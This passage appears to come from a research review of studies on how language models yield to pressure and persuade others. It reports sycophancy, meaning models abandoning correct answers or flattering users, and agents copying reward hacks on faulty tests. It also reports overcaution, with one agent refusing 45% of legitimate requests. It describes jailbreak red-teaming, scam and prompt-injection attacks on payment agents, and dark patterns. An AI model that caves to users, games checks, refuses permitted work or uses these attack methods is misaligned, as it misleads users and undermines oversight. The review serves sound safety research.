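De Marez and colleagues compared models using the kind of pressure that worked best on each one. Size, including its interaction with instruction tuning, accounted for about 63% of the differences that their analysis could explain. In 17 of 23 pairs, the instruction-tuned model was more robust than its *base model*, which is trained only to continue text. Five of the other six pairs were models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

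Among models below 7 billion parameters, instruction tuning also did more harm than good in size of effect. It typically raised the rate of changed answers by 42 percentage points in the models it made worse and lowered it by 9 points in the models it improved.

Instruction tuning makes models give way less mainly by raising the truth margin. Across all pairs, it raised the typical margin by 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the true answer by nearly 47,000. But the share of answers that changed fell only from 23.3% to 16.3%. The drop was small because answers change on questions where the model was already close to switching, and raising the margin on other questions doesn't prevent those changes. Relative to the spread of their own margins, tuned models were about as sensitive to pressure as base models.

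In the smallest models, tuning added only a modest margin and increased sensitivity, so tuned models often ended up less resistant. In tuned models, larger size increased the margin and reduced sensitivity. The table shows the median change from the smallest to the largest model in a family, with positive numbers meaning more resistance. Because each figure is a median, the two parts don't add up exactly.

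| Change from smallest to largest | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| From a larger truth margin | 2.88 | 7.68 |
| From lower sensitivity | −0.85 | 1.44 |
| Margin left under pressure | 2.19 | 9.55 |

Larger tuned models changed their answers less often than smaller ones, on questions with both small and large margins. Base models showed no clear trend, even though the larger model usually kept a stronger preference for the truth. A study of base models that counted only changed answers would therefore miss the effect of size.

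### What size does above 7 billion parameters

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same two measures and found that larger models were no less sensitive. "I think the answer is B" shifted Llama-3.1 about as much at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion, and among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, it shifted those with 32 and 72 billion parameters the most. The two studies covered different ranges of model size, so the fall in sensitivity that De Marez and colleagues found may come mostly from very small models.

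Yao and colleagues also found that, above 7 billion parameters, larger base models did not hold their answers much more firmly than smaller ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model held its answers less firmly than the tuned 7-billion-parameter model. At these sizes, post-training seems to matter more than parameter count.

Larger models did become better at judging how reliable a speaker was. Larger Qwen2.5 models gave a professor's opinion more weight relative to the user's. The tuned version with 7 billion parameters barely discounted the opinion of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", while the versions with 14 to 72 billion discounted it heavily. Counting changed answers would not detect this simple form of vigilance.

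*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested whether larger models are also more likely to change their answers when they should. The study put about 42,000 short factual questions to 14 open models, with the user suggesting either the right answer or a wrong one. Larger models abandoned fewer right answers for wrong suggestions, although most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters. In most model families, larger models were also more likely to accept a right suggestion after getting the question wrong.

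But when a model had been wrong and the user also suggested a wrong answer, larger models were no more likely to find the right one. On average, models found it in only about 10% of these cases. Firmness could be part of the reason, since a large margin makes wrong answers hard to change too.

Some of the yielding that Seo and colleagues counted was arguably reasonable, because the user's "wrong" answer was sometimes just a broader or narrower label, such as reptile instead of snake. One of the questions that models most often got wrong under pressure asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is. The wording mattered too. "We think the answer is X" halved the models' accuracy when X was wrong, perhaps because "we" presented the claim as the model's own.

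A model's size doesn't reliably predict how much it gives way to users. In *SyPS* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was the least sensitive to social cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely. In Hu and Qu's study, larger Qwen2.5 models were more susceptible. Still, in most of the evidence on factual questions, larger models yield less, at least up to about 10 billion parameters. Persuasive skill rises over that range, so susceptibility appears to fall as persuasive skill increases, though no study has measured both in enough models of this kind to confirm it.

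### Firm answers can still collapse in conversation

In most of these tests, the suggestion came before the model had answered. Yao and colleagues also let models answer first and then sent the same suggestion as a reply. Tuned models abandoned between 12% and 52% of their right answers when "I think the answer is X" was in the same prompt as the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply.

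Most of these models often gave up their answers in conversation even when the margin was large. Every tuned version of OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative, and the tuned versions of Mistral and Llama-3.1 gave up nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 was the exception and gave up only about a quarter. If a model gives up its firm answers as often as its loosely held ones, it is complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

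Post-training seems to create this compliance. When the user objected without naming an alternative, the base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, and every tuned model gave way more often than its base version. So the same training can make a model more resistant to suggestions in the prompt but more compliant when a user objects. Suttle and Lillis's legal experiment fits this pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed far more rulings when it could see that it had already ruled.

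All the models in Yao and colleagues' conversations had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so those results don't show how compliance changes with size. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) gives better evidence on newer, more capable models. Parikh put 60 models from 13 companies through scripted conversations in which a user insisted, begged, flattered or grieved. A model counted as folding if it gave up a correct fact, wrote a document it should have refused to write, or praised a plan that would cost the user money.

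More capable models gave way less often. The rank correlation between a model's score on a public capability index and how often it gave way was between −0.64 and −0.69 in two sets of scenes, the second written later as a planned replication. This is strong evidence of a trend across model generations, and it comes from long exchanges rather than single prompts. But comparisons across generations don't isolate the effect of size.

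### When following a wrong hint takes skill

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) found the opposite in an arithmetic test. Two OpenAI models were given 100 long word problems, each with a wrong hint. GPT-3.5 never gave the hinted answer, while the much newer GPT-5.1 gave it eight times. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

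However, GPT-3.5 was not very robust. It got 57 of the 100 problems wrong, though none of its wrong answers matched the hint, while GPT-5.1 got 24 wrong. Chang suggests that giving in to a hint on a hard problem takes skill, because the model has to find plausible steps from its own working to the hinted number. GPT-3.5 may have gone wrong too early to do that.

GPT-3.5's results on 500 easier problems support this explanation. On those problems, it followed wrong hints 68% or 87% of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.1 followed them 8% to 11% of the time, but with different prompts, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.1 probably yielded less than GPT-3.5 on problems that both could understand.

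GPT-5.1's eight failures fit the explanation less well. According to *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), the model worked out the right answer and noted that the hint was wrong, but still gave the hinted answer. This looks more like deference in the final answer than skilled rationalisation, and it resembles the false sums, where models endorsed claims they could recognise as false.

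### Generations do not improve in a straight line

Chang also asked models whether the reasoning in 304 short cases about cause and effect was valid or flawed. After each answer, the user said it might not be accurate and asked the model to rethink. The user gave no argument and said the same thing whether the model was right or wrong.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Right at the end |
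|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |

The OpenAI models became easier to sway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, then harder by GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5 gave more correct answers after being challenged because it started with many wrong answers and corrected all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also corrected all of its wrong answers, but it had only about ten, and it abandoned three-quarters of its right ones.

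Despite its low rate elsewhere, GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers in Saadat and Nemzer's test when asked "Are you sure?"

*Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, from University of Arizona News, reports that researchers at the university tested seven older models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which fits the idea that a model with a small truth margin is easier to persuade. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable under increasingly argumentative prompts, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret.

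Which company developed a model may matter as much as the model's generation. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes how researchers nudged chatbots towards falsehoods about popular films and novels. Claude resisted best, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the falsehoods nearly half the time.

Models don't always give way more when the pressure is spread over several messages. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports how often five models that handle both images and text went along with the user in their written reasoning. Grok 4.2 did so 37% of the time when the pressure came in one message and 11% when it came over several. Mistral Small 4 stayed above 55% in both cases, and the other three models went along more often over several messages.

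### Praise may follow a different course

A model that doesn't give in to users on facts can still flatter them. *Social sycophancy* means protecting a user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings when they are at fault, giving only indirect advice, or accepting a doubtful assumption. According to Yao and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they did this 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models affirmed whichever side the user took.

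*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a model can display little of one kind of sycophancy and much of the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored at or near zero on older tests. But when Haiku reasoned step by step about requests for advice, it validated the user in 80% of its replies, compared with 30% of replies written by people. That comparison used only ten prompts, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but a near-zero score on an older test clearly doesn't rule out flattery.

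Anthropic's tests suggest a small improvement between recent models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which defines sycophancy as unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or contrition. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 across about 4,000 automated investigations of each. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, so there is little room to show progress.

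The main evidence on praise and parameter count comes from much smaller models. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had six vision models score how well pictures of fantasy characters matched written descriptions. They counted a score as sycophantic if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's explanation mentioned few of the described features. The rate of sycophantic scores was 22.3% for the smallest model, with 450 million parameters, and 6.0% for one with 7 billion. Across the six models, larger size was strongly correlated with a lower rate (−0.96).

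However, no user was pressing for a high score, and a small model might mention few features because it describes pictures badly. Even one of the larger models, Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, almost never gave a low score and named missing features to support it.

Even the same model may flatter users to different degrees depending on how they access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the replies that ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash give in their chat apps with those they give through the interface that developers use. Most tests use the developer interface, so they may not accurately measure how much flattery ordinary users receive.

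## Does capability protect models and agents from hostile persuasion?

In most sycophancy tests, the user follows a script and gains nothing from a wrong answer. A hostile persuader has a goal, can change tactics after a refusal, and may be a capable model. Jailbreak experiments provide the largest set of results in which models of very different capability play both attacker and target.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

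Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models red-team one another in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to get its target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether it had succeeded. None of the attackers would refuse to take part, so the results reflect their skill rather than their willingness. The researchers measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with ten answer options.

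More capable models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average success. They were also harder targets. The best success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose, then sharply once the target outscored the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%.

Both trends fit the argument from capability, and they are much clearer than the results from ordinary arguments between models, where persuaders differed very little. The trends may be clearer partly because the range of models was wide, with the weakest having only 1 billion parameters.

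How often an attack succeeds depends on the *capability gap* between the two models. To calculate it, Panfilov and colleagues convert each MMLU-Pro score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and subtract the target's figure from the attacker's. For a typical target, the success rate p then follows this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Here are the success rates it predicts for attackers and targets at three levels of capability:

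| Attacker's score | Target scores 40% | Target scores 62% | Target scores 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| 62% | 68% | 31% | 9% |
| 80% | 91% | 68% | 31% |

The success rate rises down each column as the attacker improves and falls along each row as the target improves. When attacker and target are equally capable, the predicted rate is 31%, however capable they are. A new model can therefore be a better attacker and a harder target than the model it replaces, yet succeed against its own copy just as often. Older systems that people still use are most at risk. Against a target that scores 62%, the predicted success rate is 31% for an attacker with the same score and 68% for a later attacker that scores 80%.

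The 31% rate is constant partly because the formula considers only the capability gap between attacker and target. No attacker scored much above 62%, so the experiment can't confirm that the rate holds for equally matched models that are stronger than that. A curve based on the Qwen2.5 models predicted results against newer reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, but those targets all outscored every attacker.

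An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in the social sciences than with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness. This is plausible, but capable models score well in nearly every subject, so the somewhat stronger correlation is weak evidence for it.

### How much could be safety training?

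The three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted attack much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to their safety training. Llama 2 models sometimes refuse even harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

These exceptions show that a model can be hard to jailbreak without being especially capable. They also suggest that safety training may explain part of the trend among the other targets. Safeguards have improved over the same years as general capability, so models with higher MMLU-Pro scores may also tend to be newer models whose developers worked harder on safety. Developers rarely disclose how much safety training they do, so its effect is hard to separate from that of capability.

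Safety training can't explain the attackers' results in the same way, because the attackers no longer refused anything. So the evidence that capability improves attack is cleaner than the evidence that it improves defence. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with factual arguments, by contrast, capability clearly helped listeners but did little for persuaders.

### Scams aimed at agents

A model that gives in to a jailbreak breaks its developer's rules, but an agent can harm the person it works for while following those rules, by paying someone who is lying about who they are. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) describes social engineering of AI agents as working through social cues, such as an official-sounding role or a claim that several services have already checked a report.

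In *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent should treat only as data, such as a web page, and the agent mistakes them for orders and obeys. This differs from a scam, in which the agent believes a false story and decides to pay. The two can overlap, as when the planted text also claims authority.

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, compared 11 models as personal agents with access to simulated payment, shopping, travel and work apps. GPT-5.4 played the scammer. It might pose as a relative and ask for a small parking fee, then for a $3,000 deposit on surgery. It could only send messages, and it succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or revealed sensitive information. In a second condition, the scammer also put direct commands to the agent in its messages. The table gives the scammer's success rate on the Chinese tasks for seven of the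 models:

| Agent | Social engineering | With injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

The newest OpenAI model did best against social engineering and the smallest model did worst, as expected if capability protects against persuasion. But Seed-2.0, a leading model from ByteDance, did almost as badly as Qwen3-8B. The ranking also depended on language. On the English tasks, GPT-5.4's failure rate rose to 43.1% and Gemini 3.1's fell to 38.8%, so the two models swapped places, which general capability can't explain.

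The injected commands made GPT-5.4 far easier to exploit but Claude Opus 4.6 harder to exploit. He et al. conclude that resisting social engineering and resisting prompt injection are independent abilities. They suggest that Claude became more suspicious once it noticed the commands, since a blatant command can alert a model to a scam if the model recognises it.

GPT-5.4's failure rate was low partly because it refused so many requests, including 45% of the legitimate ones from real contacts. Qwen3-8B and Seed-2.0 carried out every legitimate request but seldom checked it first. Neither pattern is vigilance, and on average the 11 models checked only about 15% of the suspicious claims they could have checked. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in the simulator, its failure rate fell to 38.8%, and it refused only 5% of legitimate requests. Much of its earlier weakness was therefore not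 due to its small size.

The scams succeeded much more often when the agent had no way to verify the story, for instance because the supposed relative's family couldn't be reached. He and colleagues call verification the main defence, but the scammer also knew much more about the user in the tasks where the agent couldn't verify the story. Since the agents checked so little when they could, the scammer's extra knowledge may have mattered as much as the agent's inability to check.

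### When better agents give more away

An assistant has to share information to be useful, and a more capable one may share more. In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) had seven models plan holidays, house purchases and insurance by talking to a secretly hostile service agent. The service agent asked for private details under plausible pretexts. For example, a couple looking for a house might reasonably say they need a guest room, but the agent would ask who visits, how often and from where.

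Attempts to obtain private information succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Attempts to get the assistant to do something harmful, such as cancelling a medical appointment or buying needless extras, succeeded in 2% to 60%. The more capable assistants completed more of their tasks but also leaked more private information, which is the opposite of the jailbreak trend. The request for guest details is hard to refuse because it is close to something the service needs, and a model that is good at supplying relevant details can give away many of them.

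A website's design can also mislead an agent without any argument. *Dark patterns* are designs that steer people towards choices they didn't intend, such as a checkout page with expensive delivery already selected. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 600 generated tasks containing dark patterns. The designs worked on the agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. The agents completed almost every task on the same sites without the designs, so task difficulty doesn't explain the failures.

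Messages about what other shoppers were doing worked especially well on the agents, steering them in 60% to 94% of tasks, but they steered people in only 18%. People have seen similar messages for years, such as notices that twelve others are viewing a hotel room, and many have learned to ignore them.

Cuvin and colleagues report that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more, but their main comparison doesn't clearly show this trend. When the agents ran on the same software, dark patterns succeeded 78.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 70.8% against the newer GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly equal rates. The safest reading is that capability gave these agents little protection.

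### Pressure from a group

Many systems have one agent gather opinions from others and then decide. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested such a *representative agent* by giving it the opinions of five peers, some of them instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows the representative's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity where the right answer was "unknown" because the text didn't contain enough information. The peers used the same model as the representative, except that o4-mini's peers were GPT-4o.

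| Representative | No opponents | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 90% | 79% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96% | 96% | 94% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93% | 92% | 80% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 91% | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 88% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 93% | 74% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 99% | 67% | 28% |

Most models coped when two of their five peers opposed them but lost accuracy when a majority did. The larger Qwen model did much better than the smaller one against three opponents, but worse when all five peers were wrong. Reasoning didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy, as o4-mini's results show.

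The prompt probably made the collapse worse. Its instruction to the representative was to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", without explaining its choice. If a model takes this instruction literally, it can give only one answer when all five responses agree. The drop with three opponents, when two peers still argued for the right answer, is better evidence of group pressure.

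It is also unclear whether the number of opponents matters or only the number of messages, because Ko and colleagues increased both together. Boots kept the number of reports constant and compared one publisher with several, all relying on the same unsupported source. Qwen3-4B wrongly treated the claim as verified 75.0% of the time with one publisher and 78.3% with several, a difference too small to establish that adding publishers had an effect. This agrees with Hu and Qu's finding that repetition sways models even with no named speaker, but the rate with one publisher was already so high that adding more had little room to raise it.

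More capable opponents caused larger losses in accuracy. Three 7-billion-parameter Qwen opponents lowered a 7-billion-parameter representative's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by about 9 points, and three 14-billion-parameter opponents lowered it by about 16. For a 14-billion-parameter representative, the losses were about 9 and 15 points, so doubling the representative's size hardly reduced them. Opponents from the representative's own family may have an advantage, since the larger Qwen misled both Qwen representatives on these questions more than GPT-4o did.

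The length and style of opponents' arguments affected the two Qwen models differently. When a single opponent wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the smaller model lost 3 to 4 points on the questions about social groups. The larger one lost about 10 points on those whose text contained the answer and almost none on the rest. Opponents who claimed expertise or made their arguments look logical had little extra effect on the smaller model but lowered the larger one's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Ko and colleagues suggest that better social reasoning makes a model more sensitive to skilled rhetoric. That would support the flexibility hypothesis, but a comparison of two models from one family can't establish it.

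### Pushing an agent to extremes

A persuader can also do harm by strengthening a view the listener already holds. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play 3,309 personas based on respondents to an American survey. Another copy of the model talked to each persona for 30 turns and tried to make one of the persona's beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, the persona rated how important the belief was, how it felt about the belief's supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a violent protest or go to war over the belief.

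All of these measures rose compared with a neutral conversation about the same belief. They rose more when the persuader reinforced a belief the persona already considered important than when it promoted one the persona considered unimportant. Related beliefs also became more extreme. Most of the change came early in the conversation, although support for violent protest over an unimportant belief exceeded the neutral condition only after about ten turns.

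The comparison between important and unimportant beliefs was uneven. The important ones concerned matters such as work, health and money, while the unimportant ones came from a list that included preferring violets to roses. Any persuader would find it hard to get someone to go to war over a preference like that. The target was also playing a character, so its answers show how a role develops in conversation rather than what the model represents as true.

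Seckin and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size. Their results can't show whether more capable agents resist better, but they indicate that tests in which the persuader always opposes the listener miss influence that can occur without the listener switching sides. An agent set up to share its user's opinions would be an obvious target for such influence.

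### Cheating that spreads without an argument

Agents also influence each other through their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass, and told them not to write code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A shared file showed each agent what its teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it.

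Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the check, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating teammates had not argued for cheating. In another experiment, agents saw a cheat without any label, and some also saw a chat message in which the cheater recommended it. The recommendation made no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating when they saw it and 54 of 84 when they didn't. Persuasion by argument depends on how good the reasons are and how well the persuader presents them, but those 54 agents cheated after seeing only the code.

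The teammate's code may have influenced the agents in two ways. It gave them a method that worked, and the label showed them that the system would let it pass. The label clearly mattered. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance. Of 68 lone agents who read one sentence explaining that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty file and no such sentence. But the method mattered too, because most agents still copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the file. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

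A model could therefore resist arguments well and still copy bad precedents. Persuasive skill matters little to copying, since an unpersuasive agent can write code that others copy. *Mind Viruses* (2026) instead describes agents that openly persuade others to adopt a goal and pass it on. Those ideas did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about them. Warnings worked less reliably against copying. A warning from an honest teammate cut cheating to 18 of 84 agents (21%) when the cheat had no label, but after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

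The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without seeing an accepted cheat and 86% of the time after seeing one, while gpt-5.6-terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Capability is unlikely to explain these differences, because gpt-5.6-luna is much newer than GPT-4.1 and cheated more. Vaid suggests that alignment training may explain some of them. Which developer's models cheat least may also depend on the task. Vaid cites experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

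Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Although no work was labelled as accepted by the system, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so cheating did not always spread.

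### Safety per attempt and over a whole task

More capable agents are probably better at resisting a single direct attack, such as a jailbreak or a scam, though there are large exceptions. They have no clear advantage when a harmful request looks like useful cooperation, when a web page is misleading, or when the other agents they rely on are all wrong.

Longer tasks can cancel an advantage per attempt, because an agent needs to fail only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

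1 − (1 − p)^n

GPT-6 failed in 16.9% of the Chinese scam tasks. If it faced ten such scams and the outcomes were independent, it would have an 84.3% chance of failing at least once, the same as Qwen3-8B's failure rate in a single task. Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model that recognises one kind of fraud may recognise it every time, so repeating the same scam would add less risk than trying ten different ones.

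Other evidence that risk grows over a long task is mostly indirect. He et al. found that agents judged each payment separately, so a scammer could start with ¥50 and work up to more than ¥3,000. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Keeping the earlier conversation therefore seems to carry bad influence forward, and long tasks usually keep a lot of it.

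An agent with wider access encounters more attempts at persuasion and can do more damage if one succeeds. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that agents completed fewer tasks as the number of dark patterns on a site increased, and that some agents fell for a design only when it appeared alongside others. In the scam tests, Qwen3-8B lost an average of ¥3,536 of its user's money per task, about fifty times the ¥67 that GPT-6 lost. The ratio between their failure rates was much smaller. But if people trusted GPT-6 with fifty times as much money and its losses grew in proportion, it would lose about as much as Qwen3-8B.

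None of these experiments varied capability, task length and access together, so they can't show which effect is larger in practice. An agent's owner can at least control how much access it has. In Boots's experiment, agents kept requesting unapproved actions, and a separate program that checked permissions blocked every one.

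## Do the two abilities have common causes?

Comparing different models can't show why persuasive skill and persuadability might be related, so some researchers change one thing at a time. They pad an argument with meaningless text, hide a listener's earlier answer or train a model to sound warmer. If such a change affects both skill and persuadability, the two have a common cause. That cause could raise both, as the flexibility hypothesis predicts, or raise skill and lower persuadability, as the argument from capability predicts.

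### Length and repeated conclusions

A message can become more persuasive to a model without containing a better argument. Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning models persuaded more when the listener also saw their thinking. To find out why, they had Hunyuan-7B argue for wrong answers to factual questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the listener, and replaced Hunyuan's thinking with other text of the same length.

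| Text sent along with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens (word fragments) | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

The thinking added 19.5 points and the padding added 16, so about four-fifths of the gain needed no reasoning. Content still mattered, because replacing the thinking with Gemini's made the argument less persuasive than sending the argument alone. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Gemini's thinking was the only substitute they didn't match for length.

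Zhao and colleagues then varied the length of the added text:

| Added text | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

Longer text was more persuasive, whatever it contained. But 20 tokens of conclusion worked as well as padding as long as the thinking, which averaged 362 tokens. In another test, the text was always 362 tokens long and included the conclusion between one and ten times, with padding filling the rest. The persuasion rate stayed between 72% and 75%. Restating the conclusion once therefore helped a good deal, but repeating it further added almost nothing.

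The padding may have confused the listener rather than convinced it. A long run of meaningless tokens is unlike what a model normally reads, and a model that can no longer follow the question might accept the answer it was given. Sending the padding with an answer but no argument would help separate the two explanations.

Zhao and colleagues also examined the listener's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each piece of earlier text contributes to what a model writes next. In one example, each token of the conclusion received an average of 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, about 20 times as much as each token of the explanation. When they hid the conclusion and left the reasoning in place, the argument no longer persuaded the listener. This fits the idea that the listener reacted to the confident claim and largely ignored the reasons. But the conclusion also names the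 answer, so the argument may have failed simply because the remaining text didn't show which option to switch to. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that attention doesn't prove causation.

### Whether models that write at length are swayed by length

Length would be a common cause if the models that write the most were also the most easily swayed by long text. Training could produce this link if raters prefer longer answers, because a model might then learn both to write at length and to treat length as a sign of quality. The researchers added the padding themselves and used only one listener, so the padding test can't show such a link. A direct test would take many models and measure how much each one writes and how much padding sways it.

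In the sarcasm task used by Laustsen and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b was by far the most persuasive model and the hardest to persuade. Its explanations averaged 23 words, while Llama-70b's averaged 7. Other models moved gpt-oss by only 0.14 on average, but a copy of itself moved it by 0.67. Some of that gap exists because two copies can disagree only where the model's answer is unstable. The rest may arise because gpt-oss is quite receptive to explanations like its own but seldom receives them from other models.

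This could make a model's two scores misleading. If every model responded equally to full explanations, the one that wrote the fullest explanations would persuade the most. It would also look the hardest to persuade, because it would be the only one that never faced its own explanations.

### The quality of the explanation

Laustsen and colleagues tested whether listeners respond to an explanation's content or to its source. They swapped the two models' answers and explanations, so that each listener saw its own as the other model's and the other model's as its own. Before the swap, gpt-oss moved Llama by 0.58. This fell to 0.43 when Llama's own explanation was presented as gpt-oss's. In the other direction, the figure rose from 0.11 to 0.39 when gpt-oss's own explanation was presented as Llama's. They conclude that content matters more than source, and that both models found gpt-oss's explanations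 more convincing.

Llama's result is the better evidence for this. Gpt-oss might have moved towards its own original answer because it still favoured that answer, whatever the explanations said. Llama had the same reason to return to its own answer, yet it moved less towards that answer than it had towards gpt-oss's.

The effects of better content and greater length are hard to separate here. Llama often gave little more than an assertion, such as "Tone implies annoyance or frustration," while gpt-oss usually gave a reason, for instance that a remark was a plain question without the exaggeration or irony typical of sarcasm. Padding Llama's explanations to 23 words would show how much of gpt-oss's advantage came from length.

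A model that gets better at writing explanations should become more persuasive, but it will become harder to persuade only if the same ability helps it find faults in other explanations. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that models could hold coherent debates and often swayed participants and audiences, but could not show that they understood the deeper structure of the dialogue. This gives some reason to think that a model can learn to produce convincing arguments without learning to judge them.

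### Seeing its own earlier answer

A good explanation might also make the model that wrote it harder to persuade, because the model can refer back to its reasons. Laustsen and colleagues tested two parts of this idea on the sarcasm task. In one test, they hid the listener's earlier answer and explanation. In the other, they showed both models' answers without explanations.

| Listener and persuader | Original test | Own answer hidden | No explanations |
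|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72b, persuaded by Llama-70b | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Llama-70b, persuaded by Qwen-72b | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Qwen's resistance to Llama depended almost entirely on seeing its own earlier answer. Without that answer, Qwen moved nearly six times as far, and its strong backfire score of −0.58 shrank to −0.03. Llama moved just as far with or without its earlier answer, so its own brief explanations don't seem to have made it more resistant.

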